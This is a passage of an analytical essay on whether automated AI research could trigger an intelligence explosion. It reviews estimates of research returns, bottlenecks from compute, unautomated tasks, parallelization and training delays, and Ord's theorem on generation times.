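No other field of AI has data as good as Stockfish's. Researchers usually know only the average yearly improvement in efficiency over a decade or so. That is not enough to determine the three unknowns in the idea production function, λ, β and θ, which requires at least four measurements of A.

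Erdil and colleagues therefore used Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior, a spread of values considered plausible before looking at the data. For each combination of λ and β, the method compares the progress predicted from the growth in research effort with the progress that occurred, and gives more weight to combinations for which the two match. The group measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in each field. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises the results, and the table lists the central estimates alongside those for chess and the American economy.

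| Field | Measure of progress | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Total factor productivity | Researchers | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | Computing time for equal play | Tests per day | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Running efficiency | Authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training efficiency | Authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Data needed to learn a task | Authors | 1.6 |
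| Logic-problem solvers | Running efficiency | Authors | 3.5 |

All four estimates based on authors are above 1, but none significantly. For computer vision, the 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess result because its data are much better. It concludes that the evidence for a software-only singularity is not strong, though the returns may well be high enough for one.

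Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the same approach to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues took the exponents for their 17-month example from this work. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are wide. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

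The estimates for all three fields rely on publication records to measure effort and assume the same equation, so they are not independent evidence of acceleration. An error in the records or the equation would push all three estimates in the same direction, and the credible intervals do not account for such errors. Erdil and colleagues also used the same loose prior for λ as for β, which amounts to even odds that r is above 1 before any data are considered. With only one average growth rate per field, the data can shift those odds but can do little to determine the size of λ and β. The value of 1.40 for λ may therefore reflect the prior as much as the evidence from AI research.

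### Why the estimates could be too high or too low

Because r is roughly the growth of capability divided by the growth of effort, leaving out an input can distort estimates of it. The most serious omission is computing power. During the period the data cover, AI companies hired more people and also bought far more computing power for experiments. An estimate that counts only people attributes to them the progress that came from the extra computing power.

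Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI shows the size of this effect. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill instead gave compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending. Research effort then grows at about 1.15 a year, and r falls to about 0.96. A software intelligence explosion, in which labour grows and compute does not, would require a further downward correction.

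Some software improvements also depend on scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. Forethought adds that each increase in computing power may have opened up easy discoveries that researchers couldn't look for before. If so, research on a fixed stock of hardware would get no new supply of them, and β would be higher than the historical data imply.

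Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates measure only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They omit later training and the software that lets a model use tools or check its own work. According to an analysis that Forethought cites, single innovations of this kind often improve performance in a particular area as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Measures of efficiency also leave out the value of new abilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher. If so, making AI researchers better could raise effective labour by more than the equation assumes.

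Counting authors can bias r either way, because the count depends on where the boundary of a field is drawn. Language models use important ideas from computer vision, for example, but most papers on computer vision have nothing to do with language. Bloom's group left out the price of artificial light because of the same difficulty. The price fell thanks to research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and the group could not construct a matching measure of research effort.

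A wrong boundary biases the estimate of r only if research grows at different rates on either side of it, as it usually does in young fields. A new speciality starts with a handful of people and grows much faster than the older disciplines that contribute to it. Suppose efficiency grows by 60% a year, the number of specialists by 50% and the wider community by 30%. Then r is 1.2 if only the specialists contribute and 2 if everyone does. The OpenAI calculation could therefore underestimate r, since it ignores academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than at the company.

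Progress is as hard to measure as effort. Forethought reports that the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of training efficiency in language models ran from 5 to 14 months. With effort held fixed, r differs by a factor of nearly three between the two ends of that interval. Training efficiency might also be the wrong quantity to measure, because the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the efficiency of running models, not of training them. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research yields similar returns on the two measures.

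The estimates apply the equation far outside the conditions in which economists have tested it. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Automated research could multiply effort a hundredfold within months, and a λ estimated from slow growth might not apply to such a rapid increase.

### Forecasts based on the estimates

Because the data are so poor, forecasters have had to adjust the estimates by judgement. Forethought starts with the figures for computer vision and related fields, then raises r by up to a factor of two to include improvements after pre-training, and plausibly by another factor of two for new abilities. Its best guess for current research is roughly 1 to 4, or about 0.5 to 2 if hardware is held constant. Eth and Davidson conclude that a software intelligence explosion is "at least decently likely" if nobody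 acts to prevent it, but that nobody can be confident either way.

The two possible doublings and the later halving change r by more than most of the original estimates differ from 1, and Forethought bases none of these adjustments on a direct measurement. The final range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it does not settle whether r is above or below 1.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, put the chance that the software loop alone would produce accelerating progress at about 50%, leaving aside regulation and other human decisions to slow it. They also cite Davidson and Houlden (2025), who estimate r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, after allowing for new abilities and for limited computing power. The similarity of these forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because Tom Davidson is an author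 of all three and they draw on much the same data.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year. This can be higher than the 50% chance of acceleration because a large enough initial speed-up would produce three years of progress in one year even if growth then slowed.

In a Forethought example with r = 0.7, software efficiency doubles in a month when full automation begins, compared with about six months before. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so growth slows from the start. Even so, efficiency doubles about five and a half times in the first year, which is nearly three years' progress at the earlier pace. In an example from Chan and colleagues, r is well above 1 but there is no initial jump. Efficiency doubles about 3.7 times in the first year, or only 1.4 years' progress at the earlier pace,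 and most of the acceleration comes in the months after that. The size of the initial jump can therefore matter more in the first year after full automation than whether r is above or below 1.

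## Limits from compute, unautomated tasks and linked research sectors

The condition r > 1 assumes that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But researchers also need computers for experiments, people may still have to do some tasks, and each researcher may become less productive as the workforce grows very large. Any of these could slow the growth of research effort even as AI labour multiplies. Progress in other fields, such as chip design, could speed it up.

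### Research with two inputs

Let K be the compute available for experiments, L the research labour, and E the research effort that the two produce together. Economists often combine two inputs with this function:

E = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and at σ = 0 they work only in fixed proportions, like delivery vans and drivers. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, E = K^γ L^(1−γ).

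The table shows what happens to research effort when labour grows and compute does not. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is 2/3.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 22 | 1,156 |

In the σ = 0.5 column, no amount of labour can raise effort above 1.5. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider the case where AI can do all the research labour but the stock of computers is fixed. If σ is above 1, effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, the condition becomes (1−γ)r > 1. If σ is below 1, effort approaches a ceiling, so the growth exponent p falls to 1−β, the value for a fixed team. Growth could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as A rose,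 and in that case a fixed team of people could have started an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

These conditions describe the long run. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling is about 38 times the starting effort, so a large burst of progress is possible before limited compute stops it.

### The threefold cut in returns

Ho and Whitfill also calculated how fixed compute would change their central estimates of r for three fields of AI. They gave compute a weight of two thirds, the midpoint of their range for its share of research spending (0.59 to 0.75). If a company spends its money well, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. Otherwise the company could get more research by moving money from one input to the other. Labour therefore has a weight of about one third, so with compute fixed, a software intelligence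 explosion in the Cobb-Douglas case requires r/3, rather than r, to exceed 1.

The three estimates drop from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.63. If compute's share were 0.59, the highest would still be only 0.78. The correction also slows progress considerably. With the exponents behind the 17-month example of Chan and colleagues, each doubling of A took 24% less time than the one before, but with labour at a third of its former weight, each takes about 46% longer than the one before.

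The upper end of the credible interval for language models, 3.21, stays just above 1 after the threefold cut, so the correction makes acceleration unlikely on these data but doesn't rule it out. The correction also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, being exactly 1. Budget shares measure how research responds to small changes in today's mix of people and chips, whereas automation could multiply labour a thousandfold. If σ is above 1, labour's weight grows as labour becomes abundant, and the cut gradually disappears. With σ = 2.58 and r = 1.39, for instance, labour has to grow about 14-fold before progress starts to accelerate, and adding millions of AI researchers would exceed that immediately. If σ is below 1, adding that many researchers would immediately use up most of the possible gain.

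### Evidence from four AI companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering various years between 2014 and 2024. Researchers became far more expensive relative to compute over that period. A company minimizing its costs responds by using more compute per researcher, and σ can be estimated from the size of that response. If the relative price of researchers doubles, compute per researcher stays the same at σ = 0, doubles at σ = 1 and quadruples at σ = 2.

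When the two inputs were labour and raw compute, the estimate of σ was 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research uses labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

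The two answers conflict because raw compute became cheaper every year relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. Over the same period, the companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, they shifted spending towards it as its price fell, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. But if research depends on experiments at the frontier, the companies spent more on these as they became more expensive, which is consistent with researchers being a poor substitute for them.

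Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and prices:

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They call these results qualitatively similar to the main ones, but this overstates the similarity for the raw-compute column. With different compute prices, the estimate falls on the other side of 1. For the years from 2020, its standard error of 0.67 is too large to determine whether the inputs are substitutes or complements.

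The frontier-experiments column has a worse problem, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate by Epoch AI, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but would distort it if the true ratio had changed over the years.

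Even so, adding training compute to the calculation lowered the estimate of σ from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate should not have changed if raw compute were the right input, so this is some evidence for using frontier experiments instead. But there are only 27 observations, and they involve a lot of guesswork, so it is safest to treat σ as unknown.

### Getting more from each experiment

Compute is a weaker limit if small experiments can stand in for large ones. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and that further research might improve the method. They also acknowledge that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

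If researchers can learn as much from a training run a thousandth the size of the largest ones as from a full-scale run, the same computers can support a thousand times as many useful experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this raises the ceiling on research effort a thousandfold but does not remove it. More efficient algorithms don't remove it either, because they make experiments and the frontier model more powerful by the same proportion.

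For progress to keep accelerating, a unit of compute must keep becoming more valuable as AI improves. Suppose this value rises as A^ψ, with ψ between 0 and 1. If experiments and labour are complements, research effort eventually rises as A^ψ too, and the condition for acceleration is ψr > 1. With r = 1.39, ψ would have to exceed 0.72.

AI could supply such gains by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, known as research taste. It finds that the progress models get from a unit of experimental compute doubles with every 4.6-point rise in their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Putting this rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which better taste speeds up research, raised the share of simulations in which taste alone produced a singularity from 51% to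 88%. The calculation assumes that taste keeps improving at the same rate throughout the forecast. The finding is still the most direct evidence that AI can increase how much is learned from a fixed amount of compute.

A shortage of compute for training could also slow progress, even with plenty of good experiments. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that advances in pre-training methods raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. An extreme version of this pattern is

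C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T stays fixed, capability stops at T² once A has caught up with T, however good the algorithms become after that. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger. With a fixed stock of computers, they would have more reason to look for methods that work in small ones.

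### Tasks that still need people

AI research may speed up long before AI can do all of it, but the tasks AI can't do then limit how fast it goes. Suppose research consists of ten equally demanding tasks in fixed proportions, and AI learns to do nine of them instantly. The human researchers can all move to the tenth task, so research goes ten times as fast, but improving AI at the first nine tasks would not speed it up further.

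Aghion, Jones and Jones built a more general version of this argument into a 2017 model of automation and economic growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies their model to AI research. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and σ now measures how easily one task can replace another, a team of L people with unlimited AI labour can produce at most

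L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)).

In the ten-task example, α = 0.9 and σ = 0, so the formula gives 10L. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61. At that value, the limit is about 370 times the output of people alone when AI does 90% of the tasks, and about 130,000 times when it does 99%. Each task that AI takes over raises the limit more than the one before.

A fixed set of human tasks eventually stops the acceleration, but it may continue if the set keeps shrinking, even if some tasks always remain. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough. Chan and colleagues accept the argument in principle but add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they would constrain progress.

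Tadepalli works out how fast is fast enough. He assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls as A^(−μ), and that the research AI gets from a unit of compute on automated tasks rises as A^η. With fixed compute and a fixed number of people, progress accelerates in the long run only if both of these hold:

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β.

The first condition is that effective labour must grow faster than the difficulty of research, which reduces to r > 1 when η = 1. The second is that the human share must shrink quickly enough. For λ = 1, β = 0.72 and σ = 0.61, each doubling of A must let AI take over at least 18% of the tasks that still need people. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. More efficient AI still can't do the tasks that need people, and automating those tasks without efficiency gains spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

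In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) says that AI's effect on any research field depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are.

Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation using data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. For the best systems, that length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with an assumption about how many research tasks are very long, and expresses each condition as a return that must exceed 1. The return on automation is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of all his simulations, and the return on efficiency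 is lower than the return on automation in 80% of all simulations.

Those near-even odds depend most on the speed of efficiency gains, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of values produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The model also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute they need for experiments. A shortage of experimental compute could stop an explosion even where both conditions hold.

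### How many researchers can work at once

Even without these bottlenecks, the idea production function has the odd property that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same factor, some number of researchers could do a decade's work in ten minutes.

The economist Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the tools available at any given time limit how much research effort can be put to use. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. They have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. These steps have to happen in sequence, however many engineers join the team. Better tools could shorten them, for example a simulator accurate enough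 to test many changes at once.

Trammell calls these tools parallelization technology. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work. The outcome under full automation depends on how fast those means improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the limit never matters and the usual condition on r applies.
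- If they improve more slowly than that, but still faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

An r above 1 is therefore still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs in this model, but no longer sufficient.

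For AI research, Trammell identifies two sources of the limit. Experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and extra computers don't shorten that sequence. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. AI systems might be much better than people at this coordination, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share every log and result. He expects the number of researchers who can usefully work together to rise greatly but stay finite. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a smaller, more varied team.

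Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and measuring how progress depends on group size. In a related test described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR spent increasing amounts on AI agents working on the NanoGPT problem. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off in the low thousands of dollars per run, while human contributors continued to make progress at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that returns to additional AI labour on this kind of problem currently diminish quickly. It is weak evidence about a large team, because the agents' curve comes from a single run.

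### Linked research sectors

The models discussed so far hold the stock of chips fixed and let only software improve. When AI also speeds up research on chips, or earns money that pays for more of them, the feedback loops can strengthen one another. Davidson and colleagues model research as a network of sectors in which progress in one makes research in the others more productive.

Consider software, with level S, and chips, with level H. Suppose that

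dS/dt = kS^0.8 H^0.3 and dH/dt = kH^0.8 S^0.3.

If chips stop improving, software follows a power law with p = 0.8 and its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips if software stops improving. If both improve and start at the same level, they stay level, and each follows a power law with p = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so both growth rates rise.

For unequal sectors, let a and b be the exponents on each sector's own level (0.8 in both equations above), and let c and d be the exponents on the other sector's level (0.3 in both). When a and b are below 1, the pair accelerates if

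cd > (1−a)(1−b).

For growth to accelerate, the product of the two cross-effects must exceed the product of the two shortfalls. In the example, 0.09 exceeds 0.04. If better software helped chip research but better chips did nothing for software research, one cross-effect would be zero, and there would be no feedback loop between the two sectors. With more than two sectors, the condition uses a table of how much each sector's level affects every sector's speed of progress. Davidson and colleagues show that growth accelerates when the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number measuring the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

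When one sector is just short of the threshold, weak cross-effects between it and another sector can produce acceleration. If a is 0.95 and b is 0.5, a cross-effect of 0.3 in one direction and 0.1 in the other is enough, although the acceleration would be extremely slow.

Investment can also create a feedback loop, because better AI raises output and part of that output pays for more research and more computers. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that full automation of software research, together with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. Chip design and the wider economy therefore need hardly any automation to contribute in this simulation. Full automation of software research is a much more demanding condition, because it assumes that no software task still needs people. The six years is the time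 until the equations reach infinity, not the time until AI reaches any particular capability.

Cunningham and colleagues observe that the economic loop already operates for individual companies, because better models bring in revenue and investment that buy more chips. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If compute and labour are complements and compute grows at a steady rate, the software level A eventually grows at r times that rate. With r near 1, software would keep improving about threefold a year, however many AI researchers there were. Under this compute bottleneck, progress would be fast but would not accelerate unless compute grew faster.

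The economic loop also needs abilities that people will pay for, whereas the software loop needs only skill at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve quickly on tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimising code, but slowly on others. Software progress could then accelerate without raising economic output much, which would leave little extra money for chips.

### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

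Because definitions of recursive self-improvement vary so much, Cunningham and colleagues replace the term with "self-sustaining acceleration". It occurs when AI is enough to keep speeding up progress in AI capabilities without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their condition does not require full automation. It multiplies three quantities:

- the returns to research, r;
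- the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in AI capability;
- the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1. This approach has the advantage that each quantity can in principle come from measurements at AI companies today, without an equation for how people, AI and compute combine.

The group takes r to be 1, on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% per point.

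The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain. The group thinks even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because engineers estimated it themselves and engineering is only part of research effort.

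The comparison is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency across the whole software stack improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7% per point, below the reported gain. But OpenAI stated in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. The average over 16 points also hides any recent rise, and the group expects later points to have added more than earlier ones. The condition also leaves out better choice of experiments, which *TasteVal* adds as a second route from capability to progress.

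Acceleration might not last even if the threshold were passed. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that process could accelerate for a while, but even if it eventually needed no compute, the total compute needed for training would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts and consider them very likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others.

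## Delays in the loop and ceilings on growth

In the equations so far, an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better training method doesn't improve the AI workforce until someone has trained and deployed a system that uses it. Ord argues that this delay largely determines whether modeled capability can reach infinity.

### Counting passes round the loop

Ord uses the term "generation time" for the wait between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build, borrowing it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. He also gives the example of a microphone that picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Listeners often don't notice such short steps, and a smooth curve describes them well enough, but steps in AI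 research can last months or years.

Let Aₙ be the capability after n passes. Each pass adds an amount that depends on the level already reached:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ).

If every pass takes six months, 20 passes fit into ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so their sum is finite. The same is true for any date, because only finitely many passes come before it, so no singularity can occur, however fast f grows. The passes can differ in length, provided none is shorter than some fixed minimum.

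The law f(A) = A² produces a singularity in a continuous equation. If capability A instead grows in discrete passes, each adding A², there is no singularity, but growth is still double exponential. Starting from 1, capability reaches 1,806 after four passes and about 11 trillion after six. If each pass takes six months, six passes take three years.

Under continuous laws, growth is superexponential without reaching a singularity only in a narrow band around A log A. With a fixed generation time, this kind of growth occurs whenever f grows faster than proportionally to A. Ord therefore regards it as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop.

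### Generation times that shrink

A singularity becomes possible if the passes through the loop keep getting shorter. Ord describes a simplified version of Solomonoff's model, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

It isn't enough for the generation time to approach zero. If the passes take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length grows without bound, so only finitely many of them come before any given date. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. When A grows in steps, it has a finite-time singularity if and only if

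- the generation times have a finite sum, and
- the improvements have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many passes finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many passes. If the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum, infinitely many passes finish by a finite date, and A grows beyond every level by then.

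A process that exceeds one condition by a wide margin still has no singularity if it fails the other. Ord shows this with two processes. In the "multiplying" process, pass n takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. In the "adding" process, pass n takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Only the adding process has a singularity.

Suppose time is measured in years and both processes start at A = 1. The multiplying process reaches 2, 8 and 2,048 after its first three passes. After the fourth, 25 months from the start, A has 620 digits. The adding process takes about 50 years to reach 70 and reaches its singularity after about 101 years. The multiplying process has no singularity, but it is the more dangerous of the two for nearly all of that century. The theorem classifies processes by their behavior in the limit, which can be a poor guide to how fast they grow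 at first.

Both conditions, like the integral test for continuous laws, concern infinitely many steps, so no finite record can show whether they hold. Ord still thinks it is useful to know how quickly and how far companies can reduce the generation time. He suggests governments could require frontier AI companies to report it.

### Generation time and doubling time

The doubling time depends on both the length of a pass and how much it achieves:

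doubling time = generation time / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁).

A one-month pass that doubles A and a two-month pass that quadruples it both give a doubling time of one month. The doubling time can also shrink toward zero while the generation time, the length of each pass, stays fixed. Suppose each pass takes six months and squares A, taking it from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. These passes contain one, two, four and eight doublings, so the doubling time falls from 6 months to 3, then 1.5, then 0.75. A stays finite because every pass still takes six months, though a forecaster might extrapolate the falling doubling times to a singularity.

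The 17-month example from Chan and colleagues uses only doubling times. Its ninth doubling takes about two weeks, much less than a frontier training run takes today. For the example to work, passes through the loop must become much shorter or each one must produce several doublings.

### A fixed delay in the economists' equation

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for the idea production function. They suppose that a new idea adds to the research workforce only after a deployment delay D, while the difficulty of finding further ideas depends on the current level of A:

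dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) [kA(t−D)]^λ.

Here c and k are constants, and A(t−D) is the capability level a time D ago. If D is three months, the AI researchers at work in June use March's software. The size of the workforce between June and September therefore depends only on the values of A between March and June, which are finite. A finite workforce makes finite progress in three months, so A is still finite in September. The same argument applies to every later three-month period, so there is no singularity, however large r is. Li and colleagues prove that this also holds if ideas arrive at random times.

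For r above 1, they find that in the long run

log log A(t) / t approaches log r / D.

The logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r in each period of length D, which is double exponential growth. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, log A eventually doubles every 6.4 months, so A is squared in that time. With a one-month delay, A would be squared every 2.1 months.

The table shows how much difference the delay makes with the exponents from the 17-month example, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. In each column, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months if the rate stayed constant. In the last column, A is also constant for the three months before the start.

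| Month | Constant growth rate | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 4.8 |
| 18 | 16 | infinite since month 17 | 13 |
| 24 | 40 | – | 52 |
| 30 | 100 | – | 330 |
| 36 | 260 | – | 4,800 |

A fixed delay rules out a singularity but doesn't make growth slow. Here, the delay keeps A below the constant-rate column for over 18 months, partly because the workforce doesn't grow at all until month 3. By the end of the third year, though, A is doubling in less than six weeks and is nearly 20 times the constant-rate value.

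The proof requires all the feedback to pass through the delay, so, as Li and colleagues point out, it doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel. Some improvements to AI take effect very quickly, but hardly any are instantaneous.

### How long the loops take

AI can contribute to its own improvement through several loops of very different lengths. The table combines rough figures from Ord and from Forethought.

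| Loop | What causes the wait | Rough time per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) | Rewriting and testing the software | Seconds to days |
| Post-training | Further training of an existing model | Days to months |
| Pre-training | Training a new model from scratch | About three months |
| Chip design | Changing factory processes and making the new chips | Many months |
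| Chip production | Building new factories | Years |

The times within a row also vary. A factory can often start making a new chip design without delay, but a better lithography machine, which prints circuits onto silicon, first has to be built and installed. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced lithography takes decades.

A fast loop can keep running while a slower one is delayed. Even if AI took over software and chip research on the same day, the software loop could complete several cycles before the first better chips arrived. Forethought expects developers in a hurry to use the fastest loops first and move to slower ones as the gains run out, while also looking for ways to shorten the delays.

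The fastest loops probably stop producing gains early. Ord considers an AI agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding while the model stays the same. The agent might make some progress, but he thinks it is very unlikely to keep improving without limit, because scaffolding is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. The gains could still be substantial, as they have been for other improvements made after pre-training.

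### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Pre-training is the main delay in the software loop. Chan and colleagues say that runs can take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence on how much this would slow an intelligence explosion. They mention post-training the same model repeatedly as one way to avoid the delay, but nobody knows how far this can go.

Until recently, training runs for frontier language models were getting longer. Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that their length had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected the trend to end around 2027, when runs would reach about nine months, because beyond that length a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms.

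The nine months comes from a simple calculation. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting L years before that date gives L years of training but misses the improvements made in those years. If chips and algorithms together improve at a growth rate g, the value of the run is proportional to Le^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month, so faster progress gives companies a reason to shorten their runs.

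Companies would also need a way to shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, argue that companies could use part of each gain in training efficiency to do this. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use the remaining tenfold gain to train a more powerful system. They suggest that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, the length of a run could eventually approach zero.

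For a singularity, Ord's theorem requires the total length of all training runs to be finite, not just each run to be shorter than the last. Runs of 100, 50, 33 and 25 days, and so on, have an infinite total length. If each run instead took 10% less time than the last, starting from 100 days, the total would be 1,000 days. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum that no company can reduce further, which would rule out a singularity even then.

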